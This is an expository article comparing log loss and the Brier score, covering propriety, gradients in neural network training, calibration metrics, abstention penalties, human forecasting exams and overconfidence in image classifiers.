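# How log loss's unlimited penalty for confident errors affects calibration, hedging and refusal in AI models

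## Log loss, the Brier score and the price of a confident error

A probability forecast uses a number between 0 and 1 to express how likely something is to happen or be true, such as 0.7 for rain tomorrow or 0.98 for a photograph showing a dog. A scoring rule is a formula that grades the forecast against the actual outcome. Weather services use these grades to check their forecasters, and machine-learning engineers use them to train models, adjusting a model's internal numbers after each batch of examples to improve its average grade.

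Most neural networks that sort things into categories, and the language models behind chatbots, are trained to minimize log loss. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. It is also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, and without the minus sign it is called the log score, for which higher is better. Log loss has no upper limit. It is 4.6 if the forecast gave the actual outcome a probability of 1%, 13.8 if the forecast gave it one chance in a million, and infinite if the forecast gave it zero. The best-known alternative, the Brier score, is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, which never exceeds 1 for a yes-or-no event.

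The mathematics of log loss and the Brier score gives less support than one might expect to the idea that training with an unlimited penalty for confident mistakes makes a model cautious. Caution here would mean understating what it knows or declining to answer when in doubt.

### Both scores reward the honest probability

Write q for the stated probability of "yes" and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then, with ln for the natural logarithm:

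- log loss = −ln q if y = 1, and −ln(1 − q) if y = 0
- Brier score = (q − y)²

Lower is better for both log loss and the Brier score. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) addressed a practical problem at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could improve their scores more by studying the scoring scheme than the weather. He called this "hedging" or "playing the system". His formula adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome for every category, counting both rain and no rain, so the worst possible score is 2. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) distinguishes this sum form from a mean form, which divides by the number of categories and has a maximum of 1 for a yes-or-no event. Anyone comparing published Brier scores has to check which form each author used, because the sum form gives twice the mean form's score for a yes-or-no event.

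A scoring scheme can easily reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster who states a probability q of snow earns q points if it snows and 1 − q points if it doesn't. If she believes the chance of snow is 60%, she expects 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) points, or 0.4 + 0.2q. This is largest when q is 1, so she does best by claiming that snow is certain. Zhang and Ding use this scheme as a warning in *Scoring Rules*.

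A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea at least as far back as Good in 1952. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of a rule that checks only whether the forecast fell on the right side of 50%. That rule is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 70% gets the same expected score if she reports 51% or 99%.

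Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, and for a yes-or-no event the proof is short. Let p be the true probability and q the report. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not contain q, so the forecaster cannot change it. The first term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

The expected log loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope, as q changes, is

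(q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive for any q strictly between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The loss therefore falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards. The cases where p is exactly 0 or 1 need separate handling, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows that the honest report minimizes the loss there too.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of an email with a 0.7 chance of being spam. Honestly reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.210 and an expected log loss of 0.611. Reporting 0.9 raises them to 0.250 and 0.764, and reporting 0.5 raises them to 0.250 and 0.693. Moving an honest forecast towards 0.5 therefore worsens the expected score under either rule, however large the penalty for a confident error. Despite log loss's unlimited penalty, a forecaster who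 knows the right probability and reports it has an expected log loss of at most 0.693 on a yes-or-no question, the figure for a coin toss.

The proof that a proper rule rewards honest forecasts applies to the average score. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, cites earlier work showing that a risk-averse forecaster, who minds a bad score more than she enjoys an equally good one, moves her forecasts towards the middle even under a proper rule. This is part of a long dispute about which rule is better for people.

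### What a mistaken report costs

If the same answer is best under both scores, they can differ only in how much they penalize other answers. The table shows the penalty for a forecast that turned out wrong.

| Confidence in the wrong outcome | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.9801 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.9980 |
| 99.9999% | 13.8 | 0.999998 |

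When a model gives a wrong answer, each extra nine in its confidence, such as going from 90% to 99%, adds 2.3 to the log loss. The Brier score reaches four-fifths of its maximum at 90% confidence and rises by only 0.02 between 99% and 99.9999%.

These are the penalties for a single wrong forecast. The expected penalty for misreporting a probability also depends on how often the outcome goes against the forecast, and here the two scores differ in a less obvious way. If an event has a true probability of 0.9, a forecaster who says 0.99 and one who says 0.81 are both off by 0.09.

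| Report (true probability 0.9) | Added to expected Brier score | Added to expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0081 | 0.144 |
| 0.81 | 0.0081 | 0.031 |

When the true probability is 0.9, the Brier score penalizes reports of 0.99 and 0.81 equally on average, since the extra penalty depends only on the squared distance from 0.9. Log loss penalizes the overconfident report almost five times as much. Compared with an honest 0.9, a report of 0.99 lowers the forecaster's loss by 0.095 the nine times in ten that the event happens, and raises it by 2.3 the one time it doesn't. Weighted by frequency, that is a decrease of 0.086 and an increase of 0.230, which gives the net increase of 0.144 in the table. The overconfident report does worse because log loss depends on ratios of probabilities. A report of 0.99 shrinks the stated chance of failure from 10% to 1%, a factor of ten, while a report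 of 0.81 raises it to 19%, a factor of just under two.

A forecaster who isn't sure of her own probabilities still has no reason to lower her forecasts for safety. If she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.81, her overall probability is 0.90, and that is her best report under both log loss and the Brier score. The asymmetry of log loss hurts people whose probabilities are wrong in a direction they don't suspect.

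The same thing happens with probabilities near zero, because calling something all but impossible is just as confident as calling it all but certain. If the true probability is 0.1, reporting 0.01 adds 0.144 to the expected log loss, while reporting the equally distant 0.19 adds 0.031. The difference between log loss and the Brier score becomes extreme for rare events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares them for an event with a true probability of 0.001. A forecaster who gives that event a probability of zero adds one millionth to the expected Brier score, too little to detect in any realistic number of forecasts, but makes the expected log loss infinite. The paper recommends matching the score to the task and suggests the Brier score as a candidate where overconfidence is less dangerous.

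A result that Gneiting and Raftery credit to Schervish explains the difference between log loss and the Brier score. If a council sends out gritting lorries whenever the forecast chance of ice exceeds some threshold c, a forecast does harm only when it falls on the wrong side of c. Subject to technical conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of such harms over all possible thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. Log loss uses the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 101 at 0.99, and grows without limit towards 0 and 1. Log loss therefore suits someone who acts only on near-certainties, but much of its penalty comes from differences between extreme probabilities that wouldn't affect other users' decisions.

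With more than two possible outcomes, the scores also differ in how they treat the probability given to wrong answers. Suppose a forecast gives 0.5 to the right answer of a multiple-choice question. The log loss is 0.69 however the other 0.5 is divided. The Brier score in its sum form is 0.50 if the rest all goes to one wrong answer, but 0.30 if it is spread evenly over five. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that the log score is the only proper scoring rule, apart from rescaled versions of it, that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome.

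Infinite penalties are hard for software to handle, so programmers often cap log loss. The Brier score doesn't need a cap because its penalties are always finite. One way to cap log loss is clipping, which moves any stated probability into a range such as 0.01 to 0.99 before scoring. Honest reporting is still a best strategy under clipping, but the rule is no longer strictly proper because every report above 0.99 earns the same score. Another method applies a minimum only to the probability given to the actual outcome. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training language models to forecast events, proves that a minimum of 0.001 makes the rule improper, meaning that honest reporting is no longer always a best strategy. If an outcome has a true chance of 0.0005, a forecaster who said 0.0005 and one who said zero get the same penalty when it occurs, but the one who said zero scores slightly better when it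 doesn't. This kind of cap therefore rewards forecasters for rounding small risks down to zero.

### What a model in training receives

*Taming the Cross Entropy Loss* (2018) points out that the value of the loss has no effect on a neural network's training, which uses only the gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as one of the network's adjustable numbers changes. Training moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and a steeper gradient means a bigger step.

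A network's last layer produces an unbounded number z, called the logit, and the sigmoid function, q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts it to a probability. The slope of that function is q(1 − q), so when q is close to 0 or 1, a large change in the logit barely changes the probability.

To get the gradient for the logit, multiply the slope of the loss in q by the slope of q in z. For log loss, the first of these is (q − y)/(q(1 − q)), and the denominator cancels exactly:

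log loss gradient = q − y.

For the Brier score the slope in q is 2(q − y), and nothing cancels:

Brier gradient = 2(q − y)q(1 − q).

*Random Feature Representation Boosting* (2025) derives the log loss result for any number of classes as well. The gradient for the right class is its probability minus 1, and the gradient for each wrong class is that class's probability.

The next table applies both formulas to an event that did not happen (y = 0), so a high q is a mistake.

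| Stated probability q | Log loss gradient | Brier gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.002 |

As q, the probability assigned to the wrong answer, approaches 1, the log loss goes to infinity, but its gradient with respect to the logit levels off at 1. That is about twice the gradient for a coin-flip forecast. However an unlimited penalty affects a person who fears it, a network trained by gradient descent receives only a bounded gradient at the logit.

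The Brier score, which is bounded, has the opposite problem of barely correcting the errors that most need it. When a model assigns probability q to something that doesn't happen, the gradient of the score with respect to the logit is largest at q = 2/3 and shrinks as q rises further. A forecast of 0.99 therefore gets about the same correction as a forecast of 0.10.

LibreTexts' *The cross-entropy cost function* trains a single artificial neuron to output 0. With squared error, the neuron soon gets down to about 0.09 if its output starts at 0.82, but hardly changes for the first 150 or so rounds of training if it starts at 0.98. With log loss, it learns quickly even from 0.98. The squared-error and log-loss runs used different step sizes, so their absolute speeds aren't comparable, but the neuron learns slowest under squared error when it is most wrong, which is when it learns fastest under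 log loss.

Golik, Doetsch and Ney (2013), in *Cross-Entropy vs. Squared Error Training*, found the same thing in speech and handwriting recognition systems. They trained networks with each loss and searched for settings that would suit squared error. From random starting points, the speech system got 30.9% of words wrong after log loss training and 47.4% after squared error. For handwriting, the figures were 22.7% and 24.4%. When they took the networks already trained with log loss and continued for a few rounds with squared error, the error rates fell slightly, to 30.5% and 21.9%. Squared error was therefore a good training target, but it was hard to reach a good solution with it from a random start, where the network makes many confident mistakes.

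In logistic regression, log loss has a single valley, so a downhill path always leads to the best solution. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) gives this as a reason to prefer log loss to squared error, which has plateaus where a model can get stuck.

A fading pull can be useful when the example is mislabelled, such as a dog tagged as a cat, because the model does better to ignore it. Golik and colleagues count robustness to outliers as an advantage of squared error. Some developers combine log loss with the Brier score. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), a fast model for choosing among fixed options, was trained on a weighted average of the two. Its developers valued the Brier part because its penalty for rare confident errors is finite. An average of two strictly proper scores is itself strictly proper, so honest probabilities still get the best expected score.

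At q = 0.99, the log loss gradient is about fifty times the Brier gradient, whether the forecast is right or wrong. Log loss therefore pushes the probability up towards 1 after a right answer, and down after a wrong one, about fifty times as hard as the Brier score does. The upward and downward pushes balance only if the training examples contain errors in their true proportion. If a model gets every training example right, log loss only pushes its probabilities up.

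### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. A model is overconfident if it is right less often than its stated confidence implies, and underconfident if it is right more often. Brier's 1950 paper includes a similar check on 85 rain forecasts, in which it rained half the time when the stated chance of rain was 80% or more.

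The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9. The ECE is the average absolute gap between a bin's mean confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence and gets 48 right, and 40 answers at 0.6 and gets 26 right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. This figure doesn't show that the model was overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6.

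ECE is popular because it is easy to read, but it is a weak measure and, unlike log loss and the Brier score, not a proper score. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on combining sources of uncertainty, warns that a model with no information can achieve an ECE of zero. Roitman gives a simple example in which 60% of emails are spam and the model assigns each one a 0.6 probability of being spam. The model is perfectly calibrated but useless because it lacks sharpness, which means assigning 0.95 to one email and 0.05 to another when the evidence supports it. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, make the same complaint about ECE for AI agents that estimate their chance of finishing a task. Log loss and the Brier score reward both calibration and sharpness.

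*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that opposite errors within a bin can cancel. If half the forecasts in a bin are 0.82 for events that happen 92% of the time, and half are 0.88 for events that happen 78% of the time, the average forecast and the average event frequency are both 0.85, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) adds that binned estimates are biased and change with the number of bins, so small differences in ECE between two studies mean little.

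ECE also barely reflects the errors that log loss penalizes most. If a model assigns 99.99% confidence to every answer and is right 99% of the time, its ECE is 0.0099, which looks excellent, and its overconfidence adds only 0.0001 to its Brier score. Yet its log loss is 0.092, compared with 0.056 for an equally accurate model that assigns 99% confidence. Whether such a model counts as well calibrated depends on the measure, so a claim that a training method "improved calibration" should name the measure used.

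### Hedging, underconfidence and abstention

People use "cautious" for several kinds of behaviour that these scores treat very differently. A forecaster who says 60% about days on which it rains 60% of the time is hedging honestly, because the weather is uncertain, and both scores reward her for it. If it rains on 90% of those days, the same forecast is underconfident, and both scores penalize her for understating the chance of rain. Telling the two apart takes a record of many forecasts and outcomes.

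Abstention, or refusal in the sense used here, means giving no answer for lack of confidence, as when a language model replies "I don't know", rather than turning down a harmful request. It differs from a forecast of 50%, which still gets a score. Neither log loss nor the Brier score defines a score for abstaining, so someone has to choose a penalty for it. If the penalty is 0.5 under log loss, a forecaster does better to abstain whenever her probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, because her expected loss from an honest report is higher than 0.5 in that range. Under the Brier score, a penalty of 0.16 produces the same range. How often an honest forecaster abstains therefore depends on the penalty for abstaining, and log loss's unlimited penalty for confident errors doesn't by itself make her abstain more.

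Another approach is to make "none of these" one of the options and score it like any other answer. A fraction of the training questions for *this-that-model-1.0* included this option. The correct answer was removed in exactly the cases where abstaining was right, so that the option's presence gave no clue about whether to choose it.

The proof that these scores are proper also assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. This is true of a meteorologist or an image classifier, but not of a language model that writes an answer and then states how likely it is to be right. Such a model can get a perfect score under either rule by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%, so training that scores a model's stated confidence must also reward correct answers.

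## Human forecasters and students scored by log and quadratic rules

Both scores began as ways of grading people. Brier designed the quadratic score for weather forecasters in 1950. Later writers usually trace the log score to the statistician I. J. Good's *Rational Decisions*, a lecture given in September 1951 and published in 1952. In it, Good suggested a way to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately and noted a connection with information theory.

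Brier already wanted to discourage false certainty and thought a bounded score could do so. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who was certain of no rain every time would have scored 0.60 in Brier's sum form, and one who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. Brier wrote that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". When the Weather Bureau tried the score, he attributed some of the complaints to forecasters' disappointment at how seldom they could predict rain with confidence.

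Economists and philosophers usually call the Brier score the quadratic rule. Douven writes in *Scoring in Context* that most theorists favour either the quadratic or the log rule, and that much of their disagreement comes from the examples they choose.

### Selten's objections to the log rule

In 1998 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed four axioms for a good score:

- The order in which the outcomes are listed makes no difference.
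- Adding an extra outcome with zero probability makes no difference.
- The score is strictly proper.
- If one of two theories is true, the expected cost of believing the other is the same whichever one it is. Selten called this neutrality.

Selten proved that only the quadratic rule and its rescaled versions satisfy all four axioms. The log rule satisfies the first three but not neutrality. Suppose one theory gives an event a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.99. Believing 0.99 when 0.9 is correct adds 0.144 to the expected log loss, while believing 0.9 when 0.99 is correct adds only 0.071. Either mistake adds 0.0081 to the expected Brier score. Selten thought a fair referee who didn't know which theory was true should treat them alike.

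Selten also objected to the infinite penalty. He wrote that under log scoring, giving zero probability to something extremely improbable is "an unforgivable sin" if it then happens. He thought tiny non-zero probabilities were also a problem, because there is rarely a good reason to choose 10⁻⁵ over 10⁻¹⁰. If the event happens, the log loss is 11.5 for the first forecast and 23.0 for the second, while their Brier scores differ by only 0.00002. To make up the difference in log loss, the second forecaster would have to give a probability of 0.6 to what happened in about 63 further observations for which the first gave 0.5. Selten called the log rule hypersensitive because two forecasts can be arbitrarily close and still differ by any amount in expected log loss.

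McCutcheon replies in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2019) that the penalty is large only when the event is rare, so it hardly matters on average. A coin toss, for example, might have a third possible outcome, "other", which covers the coin landing on its edge or getting lost. If "other" has a true probability of 10⁻⁵, a forecaster who gives it 10⁻¹⁰ adds about 0.0001 to her expected log loss, and one who gives it 10⁻⁵⁰ adds about 0.001. Only an absurd forecast, such as one with a billion zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit, would add a lot. McCutcheon thinks an infinite penalty is reasonable for a forecast of exactly zero, because someone who really held that belief would accept and lose any number of bets on it.

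This answers Selten's worry about averages better than his worry about comparing theories. A scientist with only one data set, in which the rare event happened, still faces the difference of 11.5.

McCutcheon's reply on neutrality uses two independent events. Event A has a true probability of 1/4, but Pat believes it is 1/2. Event B has a true probability of 1/2, but Quinn believes it is 1/4. By neutrality, they are equally wrong. Now suppose Pat also has the correct probability for B, Quinn has the correct probability for A, and both know the events are independent. If we score their forecasts for the four possible combinations of A and B, Pat's expected Brier score is 48/64 and Quinn's is 49/64. Quinn does worse, even though the added beliefs were correct. Under log loss, adding correct beliefs about an independent event doesn't change the penalty for the original error.

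In a related example, one forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in New York and 1/2 in Tokyo, and another gives 1/3 for New York and 4/5 for Tokyo. It rains in both cities. If we score the cities separately and add up the Brier scores, the second forecaster wins with the lower total, 0.484 to 0.500. If we score the four combinations of weather as a single question, the first wins by 0.750 to 0.844. Log loss gives 1.39 and 1.32 under either method, so the second forecaster wins both ways. This consistency is useful for a knockout tournament with 64 players, which has 2⁶³ possible sets of results. A forecaster can give a probability for each of the 63 matches as it comes up, and her log losses add up to the log loss for the whole tournament. These arguments will persuade only someone who thinks a score should add up in this way, and Selten's axioms don't require it.

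### Scoring only what happened

The main theoretical argument for log scoring is that the score depends only on the probability given to what happened, a property called locality. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) proved in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* that, with three or more possible answers, the log rule is the only local rule under which a student does best by reporting honestly. Douven credits the result to McCarthy (1956).

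The proof is short. Let f(q) be the penalty when an outcome with stated probability q happens. With three outcomes, the forecaster's expected penalty is

p₁f(q₁) + p₂f(q₂) + p₃f(q₃).

If honest reporting minimizes the expected penalty, moving a little probability from one outcome to another can't improve on the honest report, so p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂) there, where f′ is the slope of the penalty f. With three or more outcomes, p₁ and p₂ can vary independently, so xf′(x) must be the same for every x. Only multiples of −ln x meet that condition and give no penalty for a correct forecast of 100%. With two outcomes, p₂ must equal 1 − p₁, so the condition only links x with 1 − x, and the Brier score also satisfies it. Shuford and colleagues assumed that f is smooth, and McCutcheon proved that the result holds without this assumption.

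In a passage that McCutcheon quotes, Shuford and colleagues call log scoring "impossible to realize in practice", because a teacher can't give a student a score of minus infinity.

To show why locality matters, McCutcheon imagines someone tossing a coin and rolling a die only if it lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7, but Amy thinks the die has a one in three chance of landing on six, while Beatrice thinks the chance is one in two. The coin lands heads. In its sum form, the Brier score is 0.140 for Amy and 0.135 for Beatrice, so Amy scores worse because of her forecast for a die that nobody rolled. Their log losses are equal because they gave heads the same probability.

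Locality also ties log loss to Bayes' rule. If one theory gave a probability of 0.6 to what happened and another gave 0.3, the evidence favours the first by two to one, a ratio called the Bayes factor. The difference between their log losses is ln 2, the logarithm of that ratio. Over a series of observations, the difference in total log loss is the logarithm of the overall Bayes factor. The 11.5 that troubled Selten therefore corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 100,000, and an infinite loss means the evidence has ruled a theory out.

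Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, describes a class of 40 students whose instructor weighted their opinions by their quiz results. Each student started with a weight of 2.5%. After each weekly quiz, the instructor multiplied each student's weight by the probability that student had given to the right answer, then rescaled the weights to add up to 100%. After six quizzes, the best student's weight was just over 8% and the worst student's was 0.013%. On the midterm exam, the students averaged 35 points out of 100. A simple average of their probabilities would have scored 61, and the weighted average 68.

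Locality has a drawback when some wrong answers are nearer the truth than others. Douven describes a student who gets a C. One colleague had predicted an A with probability 0.1, a B with 0.5 and a C with 0.4, and another had given 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The first forecast seems closer to the truth, but both get the same log loss and the same Brier score. Statisticians have devised strictly proper rules that take distance into account, though Bickel knew of no teacher who had used one for grading.

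### How the rules rank people

Log and quadratic scoring rank forecasters in the same order on a single yes-or-no question, but the order can differ when a question has more than two possible answers. Bickel tested this in 2007 on five years of Stanford midterms, in which 1,030 students gave probabilities for four answers to each of 15 questions. The students had taken the exams under the log rule, and Bickel worked out what they would have scored under the quadratic rule.

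Over a whole exam, the log and quadratic rules ranked students almost identically, with a correlation of 0.991, but the rankings could differ considerably on single questions. On one question, a tenth of the class would have dropped by at least 21% of the class ranking under the quadratic rule. On another, 28% of the students were involved in cases where a student who gave the right answer a higher probability than a classmate did would have received the same or a lower score under that rule. Bickel thought a teacher would struggle to defend such results to a class.

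Bickel's comparison is more relevant to fairness than to caution, because the students all chose their answers with log scoring in mind. We can't infer from those answers what they would have written under a quadratic rule.

### Risk aversion and hedging

Risk-averse forecasters move their probabilities towards the middle even under a proper score. Bickel found that, despite log scoring's unlimited losses, this effect is usually not worst under that rule.

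He assumed a standard form of risk aversion, called exponential utility, which has a single number R for the forecaster's risk tolerance. A smaller R means more risk aversion. If the log score multiplies ln q by b points, then for a yes-or-no question Bickel's condition for the best report q, given a true belief p, simplifies to

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (1 + b/R).

The forecaster divides the logarithm of her odds by a number greater than 1. How much she hedges depends on b/R, the ratio of the stakes to her risk tolerance. The next table shows the results of Bickel's model for both rules, scaled so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 points and a correct forecast of 100% earns 1 point.

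| True belief | Log, R = 10 | Quadratic, R = 10 | Log, R = 1 | Quadratic, R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.677 | 0.671 | 0.586 | 0.570 |
| 0.90 | 0.872 | 0.870 | 0.711 | 0.680 |
| 0.99 | 0.982 | 0.985 | 0.868 | 0.854 |

The log rule causes slightly less hedging in every row except the one for a belief of 0.99 and mild risk aversion. Hedging depends on the gap between the scores for being right and being wrong at the reported probability, and with this scaling, that gap is smaller under the log rule for any report from 0.5 up to about 0.90. The infinite penalty applies only to a report of 0 or 1, so a forecaster with any doubt can avoid it by reporting something else. The comparison depends on the scaling and the form of risk aversion, and Bickel notes that the log rule doesn't cause less hedging under every scaling.

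Experiments with people are scarcer. In a 1973 study that Bickel cites, Jensen and Peterson compared people's answers under the log, quadratic and one other proper rule. They found that the choice of rule made little difference, but that people gave lower probabilities to the answer they thought most likely when more points were at stake. This fits Bickel's model, in which the size of the stakes drives hedging under both the log and quadratic rules.

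Other incentives push people towards false certainty. Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in 2007 that two forecasters competing under quadratic scoring should give more extreme probabilities than they believe. Shuford and Brown (1974), in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, considered how cutoff scores and prizes might affect students. Suppose a student needs 5 more points to pass a test that uses the log score. On the last question, a correct answer earns 6.67 points if she gave it a probability of 100% and none if she gave it 25%. If she honestly reports a 60% chance that her answer is right, she will earn at most 4.2 points. She can pass only by claiming 71% or more.

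### Exams with an infinite penalty

Bickel's students were subject to the full log-score penalty on 15 questions, each with four possible answers. The log score for each question was as follows.

| Probability given to the right answer | Points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7 |
| 70% | 5.0 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 5% | −7.7 |
| 1% | −15.5 |
| 0.1% | −26.6 |
| 0% | minus infinity |

At the first class, Bickel told students that anyone who scored minus infinity on a quiz or the midterm would have to drop the course or take an F. Some students left then, though he doesn't know why. Those who stayed could sign a "safe harbor statement", which replaced any zero they wrote with a small number of their choice, such as 0.001, and rescaled the other probabilities to fit. The statement didn't change nonzero probabilities such as 0.0001, so students could still lose a lot of points. When students insisted that an answer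 was impossible, Bickel asked whether they had ever been sure of something and been wrong, or had ever mixed up the letters on a multiple-choice exam.

The students' probabilities were fairly well calibrated. Bickel grouped 61,800 of them into bins 0.05 wide, and most bins fell within the range that chance would explain. Four were clearly outside it, including the lowest bin and the two highest. The log penalty matters most at those extremes, but the misses may have been small. The lowest bin held almost 40% of the probabilities, so many that a gap of about 0.3 percentage points would put it outside the range.

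Some students were still badly overconfident. The lowest score was −50, from a student who was very sure of his knowledge, and the most confident student scored only 60. On one question in a midterm taken by 166 students, the class on average thought a wrong answer more than twice as likely as the right one. Some of the highest marks went to students who typically gave about a 72% probability to the answer they favoured.

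The exam results don't show whether a large loss teaches people to hedge. Bickel pooled the midterm results and did not follow individual students after a bad score. Students practised on weekly quizzes, and he reports that they got over their initial fear and that some came to enjoy the system. Good calibration could mean that risk aversion had little effect, or that competition for grades cancelled it out. There was also no similar class under quadratic scoring for comparison. Bickel wrote in 2010 that the field still lacked a careful study of how people respond to different scoring rules.

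### Clipping the log score

Anyone who runs a forecasting competition with log scoring has to decide how to handle forecasts of zero. Under the safe harbor statement, a zero counts as 0.001, and the student gets the ordinary log score for the resulting probabilities. This keeps the rule proper, while other remedies change the incentives.

If the organizer clips every forecast to between 0.01 and 0.99, a forecaster who believes an event has a 99.9% chance has an expected log loss of 0.0146 whether she reports 99%, 99.9% or 100%. Without clipping, her expected loss would be 0.0079 if she reported 99.9% and 0.0146 if she reported 99%. Clipping therefore breaks strict propriety, and the organizer can't tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

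A minimum that applies only to the probability of what actually happened does more harm. The next table gives the expected log loss for a forecaster who believes an event is 98% likely.

| Report | Ordinary log loss | Clipped to 0.01–0.99 | Minimum of 0.01 for the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| 99% | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.102 | 0.092 |

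With the one-sided minimum, her best report is 100%, even though the 2% risk she is ignoring is twice the minimum. Her penalty is then zero if the event happens and 4.6 if it doesn't, compared with 3.9 if she had reported 98% and it didn't happen. For small risks, reporting 100% lowers her expected penalty whenever the risk is less than about 2.7 times the minimum.

Ordinary clipping causes the same problem when there are more than two answers, unless the organizer rescales the probabilities afterwards. Suppose a student believes one of four answers has a 97% chance of being right and each of the others has a 1% chance. Her expected log loss is 0.168 if she reports these probabilities. If she instead gives 100% to her favourite, clipping changes her forecast to 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which adds up to 1.02, and her expected log loss falls to 0.148. A cap meant to protect overconfident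 people therefore rewards claims of certainty, and clipped log rewards for language models can do the same.

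## Image classifiers that became overconfident under log loss

Unlike Bickel's students, who got some questions wrong, a large image classifier can end up labeling almost every training picture correctly. Log loss then has few mistakes to penalize, and further training mostly raises the classifier's confidence. In 2017, researchers found that such networks were often badly overconfident on new pictures.

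### Why confidence keeps growing

Suppose a model has a single adjustable number w and two training examples. The first has x = 1 and the label "yes", and the second has x = −1 and the label "no". The model's logit is wx. Any positive w classifies both examples correctly with equal confidence, and the average log loss is

ln(1 + e^(−w)).

The loss keeps falling as w grows and never reaches zero, so there is no best value of w, and training slows down but doesn't stop. If w starts at 0 and the step size is 1, the model's confidence is about 0.99 after 100 steps and 0.9999 after 10,000. Its predicted chance of error is roughly one divided by the number of steps, so it depends mostly on how long training ran.

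Now suppose new examples look just like the old ones, but 10% have the opposite label. The model gets 90% of the new examples right in every row of this table.

| w | Confidence | Log loss on training examples | Log loss on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1.000 |

Training beyond w = 2.2 eventually triples the log loss on new examples without changing any of the model's answers. If 10% of the training examples had also had the opposite label, the upward and downward pushes on w would have balanced at 2.2 and the model would have been calibrated.

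Capping the penalty wouldn't have solved this problem. The Brier score, which has a capped penalty, is (1 − q)² on the two training examples, where q is the probability given to the right label. It also keeps falling as w grows, but its gradient shrinks faster, so confidence after 10,000 steps is about 0.995 instead of the 0.9999 reached with log loss.

Data are linearly separable if a flat boundary can divide the classes without error. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that gradient descent on log loss makes a linear model's weights grow without limit on any such data, while the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly growth in the weights, with a slow rotation towards that boundary. These results concern linear models, but they suggest how a network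 that already fits its training set could become more accurate and overconfident at the same time.

### The networks of 2017

Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an older five-layer design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while ResNet was more accurate but much too confident. ResNet's overconfidence surprised the researchers because a 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks.

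The next table shows some of their results. ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. The last column shows the ECE after a correction called temperature scaling.

| Network and dataset | Test error | ECE | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (5 layers), CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| ResNet (110 layers), CIFAR-100 | 27.8% | 0.165 | 0.013 |
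| DenseNet (40 layers), CIFAR-100 | 26.5% | 0.104 | 0.012 |
| ResNet (152 layers), ImageNet | 22.3% | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| ResNet (152 layers), SVHN | 2.0% | 0.004 | 0.002 |
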